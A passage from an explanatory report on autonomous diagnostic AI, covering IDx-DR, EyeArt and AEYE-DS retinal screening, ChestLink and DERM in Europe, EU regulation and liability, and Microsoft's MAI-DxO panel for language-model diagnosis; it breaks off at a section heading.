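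A certified photographer also took a second set of photographs of each participant, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first. Each participant also had a scan that shows the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the second set of photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. The reference standard was independent of the software and used better images than the software had.

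The investigators fixed the thresholds in advance, because a company that chose them after seeing the results could always pass. They set one pair of values that the trial had to rule out and a higher pair as goals. The table shows both pairs, the estimates and their 95 per cent confidence intervals, all in per cent.

| | Value to rule out | Goal | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | below 75 | 85 | 87.2 (81.8 to 91.2) |
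| Specificity | below 77.5 | 82.5 | 90.7 (88.3 to 92.7) |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded the 85 per cent goal for sensitivity. The estimate did exceed it, but the confidence interval extends below 82 per cent. The trial gave strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75 per cent and much weaker evidence that it was above 85.

The software produced a result for 96.1 per cent of the 852 participants who had a reference grade, although nearly a quarter of participants needed the eye drops. Ten of the 33 people whose photographs it could not use had the disease, so a failed test does not rule the disease out. Another 40 participants had no reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, still above the value the trial had to rule out.

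The trial also gives some evidence on whether an opaque system's errors are especially serious. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so 24 of the 25 people it missed had less advanced disease.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of only 33, 34 and 73 per cent against the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so they can't show how much better the software is, but they make it doubtful that a doctor's examination would have been safer.

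### What a result means for a patient

A patient who has just received a result needs to know how likely it is to be right. The trial's counts answer this for people like its participants:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software refers | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software does not refer | 25 | 556 | 581 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct, which was 173 of 238, or 73 per cent. The *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct, which was 556 of 581, or 96 per cent. So about one in four people with a positive result did not have the disease, and about one in 23 people with a negative result had it.

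These figures depend on how common the disease is. About 24 per cent of the participants in the table had it, partly because the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar midway through the trial, to find enough cases. Without those people, the rate would have been about 19 per cent. In ordinary screening it may be lower still. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × disease rate) / (sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate))

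With a disease rate of 10 per cent and the accuracy in the table, this gives

(0.874 × 0.10) / (0.874 × 0.10 + 0.105 × 0.90) ≈ 0.48

Of 1,000 people screened, the software would correctly refer 87 and needlessly refer 94, so a patient with a positive result would be slightly more likely to be free of the disease than to have it. The software would miss 13 people with the disease and correctly clear 806, making a negative result right more than 98 per cent of the time.

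The FDA treats both kinds of error as tolerable in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. A needless referral leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so later screenings provide more chances to find it.

The software would probably repeat a mistake if someone photographed the same eye again the next day. In a study described in the summary, 24 people each had ten sets of photographs taken, and 23 of them received the same result from every usable set. The chance of missing the same person twice is therefore probably higher than the 1.6 per cent (0.126 × 0.126) it would be if errors in successive tests were independent. Later screening protects a missed patient mainly because her disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse.

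### Whether explainability affected the decision

IDx-DR is partly interpretable, because its detectors correspond to lesions that any eye specialist would recognise. But the neural networks inside most of the detectors are opaque, and IDx does not publish its source code. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the design makes the software less sensitive to small changes in an image. They also expect the design to reduce racial bias, because these lesions indicate the disease in people of every race.

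The design can also help to explain errors. The software gave fewer false alarms for people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because younger people often have a shiny membrane over the retina that the software can mistake for exudates. With a network that went directly from photograph to diagnosis, they might have noticed the difference between age groups without any idea what caused it.

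The FDA's summary does mention that the software can analyse the features that matter to a retina specialist. But the rules that the agency wrote for this type of device, which Innolitics also reproduces, do not require an explanation of any individual result. They require:

- a full technical description of the software, including its algorithms
- clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals
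- tests of how much the results vary between operators and cameras
- a training programme for operators, and evidence that it works
- a plan that defines which software changes could affect safety
- labels that describe the test results and warn against using the software for other diseases

Later devices had to meet the same rules. FDA records show that the agency cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020 as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* describes a later version as an ensemble of machine learning and deep learning algorithms. A third system, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's makers, describes it as a novel use of deep learning, and its account of the algorithm mentions no lesion detectors.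 EyeArt and AEYE-DS may be closer to an *end-to-end* design, in which a network learns to turn a photograph into a diagnosis without intermediate steps that a doctor could name.

EyeArt and AEYE-DS both performed well in trials. AOP's *FDA approves AI technology for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent among 915 patients, some of them at eye clinics. In the first AEYE-DS trial, sensitivity was 93 per cent and specificity was 91 per cent. The goals, again set in advance, were 82 and 87 per cent. Both confidence intervals lay entirely above them, so AEYE-DS passed more clearly than IDx-DR. About 12 per cent of the participants had the disease, and 60 per cent of positive results were correct.

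So the lesion detectors may have made the FDA more comfortable with its first decision, but they don't seem to have been a condition of authorisation. For this task, the agency accepted evidence of accuracy in place of the explanation that advocates of waiting would require. Whether that was right depends on how the devices perform in ordinary clinics.

### Accuracy and unusable photographs in the field

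Studies since 2018 have mostly found high sensitivity, but specificity has varied widely. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* combined 15 prospective studies of various systems and estimated 95 per cent sensitivity and 92 per cent specificity per patient. Another review, *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, found specificities from 20 to 100 per cent, although all but two of the studies it covered reported sensitivity of at least 85 per cent.

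The authorised products show the same pattern. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 95.9 per cent but a specificity of only 68.5 per cent. According to *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model*, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7 per cent and a specificity of 54.0 per cent when tested on 30,405 patients in the English screening programme. If 10 per cent of the people screened had the disease, a specificity of 54 per cent would mean 414 needless referrals per 1,000 people, compared with 94 at the specificity in IDx-DR's trial. Where eye specialists are scarce, those referrals would delay appointments for people who are losing their sight.

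*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of the system, with results for 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The patients were given no eye drops, and operators made no second attempt once they had submitted a set of photographs. Staff could not obtain photographs for 10.5 per cent of patients, and the software could not analyse those of another 26.1 per cent, so fewer than two-thirds received a diagnosis.

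The European version of the software sorts patients into four grades, from no disease to severe disease. Among the patients it could analyse, it agreed exactly with an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2 per cent of cases, gave a more severe grade in 41.0 per cent and a less severe one in 4.8 per cent. The ophthalmologists might have overlooked some early disease, but this probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because the software still gave the more severe grade in 43.6 per cent of cases when they graded the same photographs. However, some of these differences, such as grading a healthy eye as mildly diseased, would not have led to a referral under the American rules.

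Patients with unusable photographs were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who received a diagnosis. Cataracts and small pupils often made the photographs unusable, and staff could not obtain a full set for half of the patients with documented swelling at the centre of the left retina. The software therefore failed to give a result more often for some of the people most likely to need treatment. These failures are safe only if the clinic sends everyone without a result to a specialist, as the label instructs.

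Getting usable photographs also depends on the operator. One nurse could not obtain photographs for 15.8 per cent of patients, and another for 3.3 per cent. On a medical student's first day, 46.9 per cent of the photographs were unusable. By the fourth day none were, but after a break of 196 days, 18.8 per cent were unusable.

Hunfeld and colleagues avoided eye drops because the drops carry a small risk and a screening clinic may have no ophthalmologist. Other programmes have made the same choice, with similar results. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists an American programme in which IDx-DR could not grade 35 per cent of images. The pivotal trial's figure of 96 per cent came from the full procedure, including drops and repeated attempts, so clinics that leave out parts of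 it shouldn't expect the same figure. Makers have responded by simplifying the photography. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes Digital Diagnostics' test of a handheld version that needs one picture per eye, and AEYE-DS produced a result for more than 99 per cent of patients.

### Whether more patients are screened and treated

The main argument for autonomous screening is that it reaches people who would otherwise miss their eye examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial that tested this with 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. Half were offered an AI eye test during their appointment. The others received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the examination mattered.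 Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group.

The trial used the software on patients below its authorised minimum age of 22, and adults' eyes are harder to photograph. But the difference is so large that convenience must account for most of it, since the patients were already in the building.

The results for follow-up are less clear. Of the 25 young people whom the software flagged, 16 (64 per cent) went on to see a specialist, which Wolf and colleagues compare with 22 per cent in the other group. But the flagged patients had just heard that they might have an eye disease, while the other group's figure covers everyone who received a routine referral. About 15 of the 25 results were also probably false alarms, based on the sensitivity of 100 per cent and specificity of 78.9 per cent that a retina specialist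 estimated after reviewing the photographs.

A Rwandan trial that Leigh and colleagues review is more informative about the effect of removing the human reader. Software screened everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned the 275 people it flagged to hear the result either immediately or three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5 per cent attended their referral, compared with 39.6 per cent of those told later. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that waiting for a human reader can cause some patients to go untreated.

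Leigh and colleagues estimate from six studies, two of them randomised, that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate this evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely and studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished. Some programmes also added text reminders or phone calls, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI.

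AI was also associated with more testing among adults in routine care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics in the Johns Hopkins health system, which treats more than 17,000 people with diabetes. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients tested each year rose from 46.1 to 54.5 per cent at clinics that introduced the AI, and stayed at about 40 per cent at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with AI. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at those clinics and fell slightly elsewhere. The study did not assign clinics at random, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. Michael Abràmoff, lead author of the pivotal trial's report, is also an author of this study and of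 ACCESS.

These studies counted examinations and appointments, and did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight. The overall effect must also be small so far, because few clinics use the software much. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose company competes with the manufacturer, put the combined share of IDx-DR and EyeArt at less than 0.1 per cent of American screenings. They blame the time photography takes and the need for eye drops.

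### Who answers for a wrong result

A family doctor who orders the test usually can't read retinal photographs well enough to check the result, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the software's errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement addresses the problem that Brown and Yamoah raised about the Tanzanian X-ray programmes, where nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake.

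Placing the cost on the maker also makes practical sense. Unlike a single doctor, the maker can compare results from many clinics, and having to pay for errors would give it a financial reason to look for them.

But a maker that accepts liability by contract is liable only for what the contract covers, and other makers may not offer the same terms. The contract would presumably cover a wrong result from good photographs, but not a clinic's failure to send a referral. A patient who went blind years later would also have to show which screening had missed her disease. If the clinic had kept the photographs, an ophthalmologist could grade them again. That would give her evidence of an error even if nobody could explain how the software had made it.

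### Why this task suited autonomous diagnosis

The software has to answer only one question about one disease, which makes it possible to test thoroughly, but it can overlook other problems that a doctor might notice. In the pivotal trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its label includes an instruction for patients to have a separate check for it. The software replaces only one part of an eye examination, so a negative result does not show that a patient's eyes are healthy.

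Retinopathy also has an established grading scale and expert readers who apply it, so investigators could tell fairly precisely when the software was wrong. But the expert readers missed some cases. Of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the readers had identified only six from photographs, while the software flagged 16. For diseases on which experts often disagree, it would be much harder to establish that software was accurate enough to work alone.

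Diabetic eye disease progresses slowly, so a patient whose disease is missed has time for another test. The same error rate would be far more dangerous in a test for heart attacks, because a patient wrongly sent home might die that night.

Finally, an eye specialist examines everyone who follows up a positive or failed test, and can correct a false alarm or show the patient what is wrong with her eye. Only negative results go without a specialist's review. But this safeguard depends on patients attending, and in ACCESS, 9 of the 25 people with a positive result had not seen a specialist within six months. A clinic that adopts the software therefore also needs staff to book the appointments and check that patients go.

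## Autonomous chest X-ray and skin cancer decisions in Europe

ChestLink and DERM, two systems with European certification, act alone only on the cases they classify as clearest. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report for a chest X-ray when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, can clear a patient referred for suspected skin cancer when it classifies the mole or other lesion as benign, and passes other cases to dermatologists. Utah's trials of AI prescribing also use this kind of escalation. Because a doctor reviews everything that either system flags, the main danger is that a system wrongly clears a patient.

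### How ChestLink selects X-rays

Developers can limit software to the clearest cases by setting a very low cut-off for calling an X-ray abnormal, such as a score of 0.02 instead of 0.5 (both figures are invented). The software would then report only the X-rays that scored below 0.02, and a radiologist would read the rest, including many normal ones. The software can be poor at difficult cases and still be safe, as long as sick patients almost never score below the cut-off.

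According to MedImaging, before ChestLink reports alone at a hospital, an audit of the hospital's old X-rays shows what share it could report, and then Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check its reports on new cases. The audit is important because a cut-off that is safe at one hospital may not be safe at another. The network that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford had an unsuitable cut-off, and would have cleared nearly everyone with fluid in the lungs if it had been working alone.

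A normal result is also hard to explain. A heat map can mark a suspected tumour, but when the software finds nothing abnormal in the image, there is no spot to mark.

### The trade-off in the Danish study

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals around Copenhagen. AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Without seeing the software's results, specialist chest radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 that were critically abnormal. The researchers also compared the software with the reports radiologists had written when the patients were treated. The table shows sensitivity in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

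| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any abnormality | 99.1 (98.3 to 99.6) | 72.3 (69.5 to 74.9) |
| Critical abnormality | 99.8 (99.1 to 99.9) | 93.5 (91.2 to 95.3) |

The comparison makes the software look better than it is, partly because sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms. A program that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent, and ChestLink flagged 309 of the 429 normal ones. Radiologists writing for a busy ward may also leave out findings that make no difference to the patient, which would lower their measured sensitivity.

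ChestLink correctly cleared the other 120 normal X-rays, which is 28 per cent of the normal ones but only 7.8 per cent of the total:

share of all X-rays correctly cleared = share that are normal × share of normal ones cleared = 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.078

It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that nine of the ten had findings of little importance, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, showed very faint signs of pneumonia, which became clear on a CT scan five hours later. The radiologist who originally reported the X-ray had also missed them.

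Of the 130 X-rays that the software cleared, one showed a critical abnormality. For a patient who has just been cleared, that rate matters more than the sensitivity of 99.8 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. Plesner's team suggested a larger study in which radiologists would still check the X-rays that the software reported.

How much work ChestLink saves depends mainly on who is being X-rayed. Oxipit's Gediminas Peksys said in 2022 that it would report about 30 per cent of cases on average (Startup Reporter, *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*). That is nearly four times the Danish figure, but the Danish patients had a median age of 69 and most had something wrong with their chests. If 90 per cent of X-rays were normal and ChestLink still cleared 28 per cent of those, it would report about 25 per cent of all X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit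 secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups on employees and drivers, most of whom are presumably healthy.

Developers can save more work by accepting more misses. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a later study by Plesner, in which another tool cleared 24.5 per cent of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1 per cent of the remarkable ones. Allowing it to miss 1 per cent raised the share cleared to 47.1 per cent. Doubling the allowed misses to 2 per cent raised it only to 52.7 per cent.

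That study also supports Xu and Shuttleworth's claim that an AI system's errors can be more serious than a doctor's. When the researchers set the tool to the same overall sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it missed more critical findings than the reports did. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the AI does not.

Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that Oxipit's ChestLink has a Class IIb CE mark, the European certificate for a device in the second-highest risk class.

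### From a photograph to a discharge

In England, a GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway with a target of 28 days for an answer. Only 6 per cent of these referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS). With DERM, the pathway has these steps:

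1. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion, using a smartphone with a dermoscope, a magnifying attachment for examining skin.
2. DERM places the lesion in one of seven categories, which range from benign to melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer. If it has features of several, DERM chooses the most serious.
3. If the category is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result, with advice on when to seek help again.
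4. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

DERM cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the pathway, including those under hair, under nails, or on the palms or soles.

The rule in step 2 makes DERM safer but its labels less accurate. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers DERM's first three months at an NHS dermatology department in north-west England. Among 318 lesions that surgeons biopsied, DERM had given the exact diagnosis for 28.6 per cent, while dermatologists who saw the patients had done so for 61.6 per cent. A label of melanoma may mean only that DERM could not rule it out. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest giving doctors broader labels, such as "malignant" or "benign", to reduce the risk of automation bias.

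DERM received a Class III CE mark, for the highest-risk devices, in February 2025. NICE had been more cautious. In its draft guidance, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), it wanted more research before the NHS used DERM at all. The final guidance, in May 2025, allowed three years of use on several conditions:

- Skin Analytics must collect evidence on accuracy and on dermatologists' workload, and confirm its progress every year.
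- A health professional must review the cases of people with black or brown skin.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy and add other safeguards where necessary, which may include a professional's review for everyone.

NICE does not ask for an explanation of any individual result, but NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals inform patients and get their consent before using DERM.

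### Missed cancers and the second reading

Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, combined data from Skin Analytics and estimated that DERM has a sensitivity of 96.1 per cent for cancer and a specificity of 65.4 per cent. If 60 of 1,000 eligible patients had cancer, this would give approximately:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
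| DERM refers | 58 | 325 |
| DERM clears | 2 | 615 |

About one in 260 cleared patients would have cancer, so an all-clear would be right 99.6 per cent of the time, close to the company's own figure of 99.5 per cent. But cancer is so rare on this pathway that clearing every patient without examining them would be right 94 per cent of the time, so sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, is the better measure of what DERM adds. Some trial data in Walton and colleagues' review were less favourable, with about 1 per cent of patients discharged with cancer. Most of these had basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and rarely spreads.

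Many hospitals have a dermatologist check the photographs that DERM classifies as benign, which the NHS calls a second read. Skin Analytics has argued for years that this is unnecessary. Its team reported that none of 1,783 patients cleared by a newer version of DERM at two hospitals had cancer, and concluded that the second read could stop. In a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) questioned these data because the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell after the hospitals switched to the newer version, from 15.9 to 8.0 per cent at one and from 15.5 to 9.6 per cent at the other. New software cannot change how many patients have cancer, so they suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy and that the study had counted them as healthy.

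Skin Analytics' later dataset is much larger. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report sensitivities between 96.9 and 98.1 per cent for the main skin cancers. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second reading. However, all the authors work for the company, and 22.5 per cent of the lesions had no confirmed outcome.

Earnshaw and colleagues checked DERM independently at their hospital, where dermatologists reviewed its assessments of 311 patients whom it would have discharged. The dermatologists sent 80 of these patients for an appointment, 35 had a biopsy, and four had cancer: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. The four cases are 1.3 per cent of the 311 patients, with a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.3 per cent, so the result does not contradict the company's figures.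 Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the dermatologists' review "may be premature".

NICE lists a price of £17 for a second reading by the company's own dermatologist. At that price, 311 readings would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found, plus the cost of the 80 appointments and 35 biopsies. Many people would think that worth paying, but dermatologists are scarce, and the time they spend on second readings is not available for other patients. Skin Analytics estimates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would free about 900 appointments by stopping second readings.

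NICE reports that at two hospitals, these reviewers overturned 40 to 50 per cent of DERM's proposed discharges. Most of those patients did not have cancer, so the reviews mainly led to extra appointments, but they also found some cancers that DERM had missed. NICE cites an estimate that a review could raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent. If 60 of 1,000 patients had cancer, that would mean finding about two more cases.

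NHS England suggests that hospitals start with second readings and stop once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". This initial period is a sensible way to check whether staff take good photographs and exclude the right patients, but it does not establish how often DERM misses cancer. Stopping completely would make the miss rate harder to measure, because nobody would examine cleared patients unless they came back. A hospital could instead keep reviewing a random sample, which would cost less than reviewing everyone. If 0.5 per cent of cleared patients had cancer, reviewing 1,000 would reveal about five cancers, provided that the reviewers recognised them.

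### Darker skin

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of British skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, so a fault that affected mainly these patients would hardly change the overall figures. The studies NICE reviewed included almost nobody with black skin. Of the two studies for which it gives figures, one had none and the other had 1 per cent.

There are reasons to suspect a difference. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of many skin AI systems, found an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Skin Analytics responds that DERM has not missed a cancer in patients with the darkest skin types. That is encouraging, but the number of cancers must be small. McLauchlan and colleagues' data contain 9,643 confirmed skin cancers, and 0.5 per cent of that is 48. If software finds all of 48 cancers, the highest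 miss rate that remains plausible is given by

(1 − miss rate)⁴⁸ = 0.05

which is about 6 per cent. DERM misses 2 or 3 per cent of cancers overall, so even a perfect record in this group could not rule out a miss rate twice as high.

NICE's requirement for human review is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but dermatologists are not a perfect safeguard either. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin and more often put these patients on the non-urgent waiting list. Lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM does not assess, are more common in Black and Asian people. These lesions go directly to a dermatologist, so Black and Asian patients will benefit less from any time DERM saves.

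### DERM's expansion in 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM will go live from autumn 2026 at all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, a region of 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts already used it. Skin Analytics expects up to a third of urgent referrals in the region to end without a first outpatient appointment.

There is less evidence that patients get answers sooner. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared waiting times at 24 trusts before and after they introduced an AI system of this type. Some trusts improved and others got worse, with no consistent change in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days. Waiting times depend on much besides the software, so this doesn't show that DERM fails to save dermatologists'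 time. But it weakens the case for accepting more missed cancers in return for faster care.

In June 2026, the company also moved closer to direct AI-to-patient diagnosis by launching DERM Zero, which works on an ordinary smartphone without a dermoscope, a hospital appointment or a clinician's review (Skin Analytics, 2026). Evidence from the hospital pathway only partly applies to DERM Zero, because no GP has selected the patients and no trained photographer takes the picture. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports that skin AI systems had an average area under the curve of 0.90 in specialist settings and 0.81 on smartphones.

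### What European law requires

No EU law clearly entitles a patient to an explanation of a single diagnosis from ChestLink or DERM, although data protection law may come close. Great Britain accepts the CE mark but has its own data protection and liability rules, so the EU's apply to DERM only when it is used in the EU.

The Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Class IIb covers decisions that could cause a serious deterioration in health, and Class III covers those that could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a *notified body*, an independent organisation appointed by national authorities, checks the evidence. After launch, the manufacturer must keep collecting data and, for devices in these two classes, update its safety report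 at least once a year. Like the FDA's rules for retinal software, the regulation lets a manufacturer rely on tested performance without explaining individual results.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Developers must use suitable training data and tell hospitals how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. They must also ensure that hospitals can interpret the output, but they have to provide information that helps explain it only "where applicable". An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply directly.

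The Act's rule on human oversight probably doesn't prevent autonomous diagnosis. People must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. The Act requires two people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A hospital could therefore probably comply by auditing ChestLink's reports and switching it off if too many were wrong, without a radiologist reading each X-ray.

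Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for certain listed uses. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not diagnostic devices in general. So a patient whom software ranked as non-urgent in an emergency department might have a right to an explanation, while a patient whom DERM cleared of cancer would not. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the network's calculations.

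The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Clearing someone of suspected cancer is probably such a decision. To use health data for it, the hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient could usually demand that a person intervene, and could contest the decision. These rights are close to the appeal that Blackman and Veerapen want.

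The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

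If courts apply the same standard to diagnosis, hospitals may find it hard to meet. A credit agency can say that a higher income would have changed the score, but anyone explaining DERM's answer can say little of use about which of a photograph's millions of pixels would have changed it. A hospital could try to avoid the rule by having a doctor approve each result. However, in an earlier credit-scoring case, from 2023, the court treated a score as an automated decision in itself if the recipient relied on it heavily. Having a doctor who approved nearly everything might therefore not exempt the system from the rule.

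Duffourc and Gerke (2023), in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, consider an autonomous system much like ChestLink that reports a patient's abnormal X-ray as normal. The patient could sue a radiologist who made this mistake through carelessness. But if the software worked as its developers intended, the manufacturer followed the rules and the hospital chose and used the product sensibly, Duffourc and Gerke think her claims against all of them would probably fail, leaving her legally worse off.

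Duffourc and Gerke discussed two proposals from 2022. The Commission has since withdrawn the one on fault in AI cases. The other became the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must normally show that the product was defective and caused her injury, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once she has shown that it is likely.

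This makes opacity less of an obstacle for patients, who don't have to explain how the network failed. But it may not help someone whose cancer was among the 2 or 3 per cent that DERM misses when it performs as its certificate allows. The manufacturer could argue that an error within a known and accepted rate does not make the software defective, and the directive does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

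## Language models that diagnose and state their reasons

ChestLink and DERM give only a result, but a language model can also give reasons. If someone asks why it suspects a blood clot, it can cite the patient's swollen calf, recent long flight and fast pulse. If those reasons are what led to the diagnosis, opacity is a much smaller problem for language models than for image networks. But training rewards a model for producing likely text, and a convincing account of a diagnosis may have little to do with how the model reached it.

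### MAI-DxO's simulated panel

The Microsoft system that Emanuel and colleagues cited in *JAMA* is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that guides an existing language model, such as OpenAI's o3, through a case step by step. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for their difficulty and teaching value.

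Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. MAI-DxO then works in rounds, with one language model playing five doctors:

1. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
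2. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
3. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
4. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
5. Dr. Checklist checks that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.
6. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis.

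In the version with a budget, another component estimates the cost of each order, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the price.

The updating in step 1 is supposed to follow Bayes' rule, which for two competing diagnoses is

new odds = old odds × (how common the finding is in the first disease / how common it is in the second)

If the panel considers lymphoma half as likely as an infection, the odds of lymphoma are 1 to 2. A biopsy finding that is ten times as common in lymphoma as in infection should raise those odds to 5 to 1. But the model generates its probabilities the same way it generates any other text, so they may not follow Bayes' rule.

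One case shows how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison in the first round. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, he admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

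### MAI-DxO's results and the doctors it competed with

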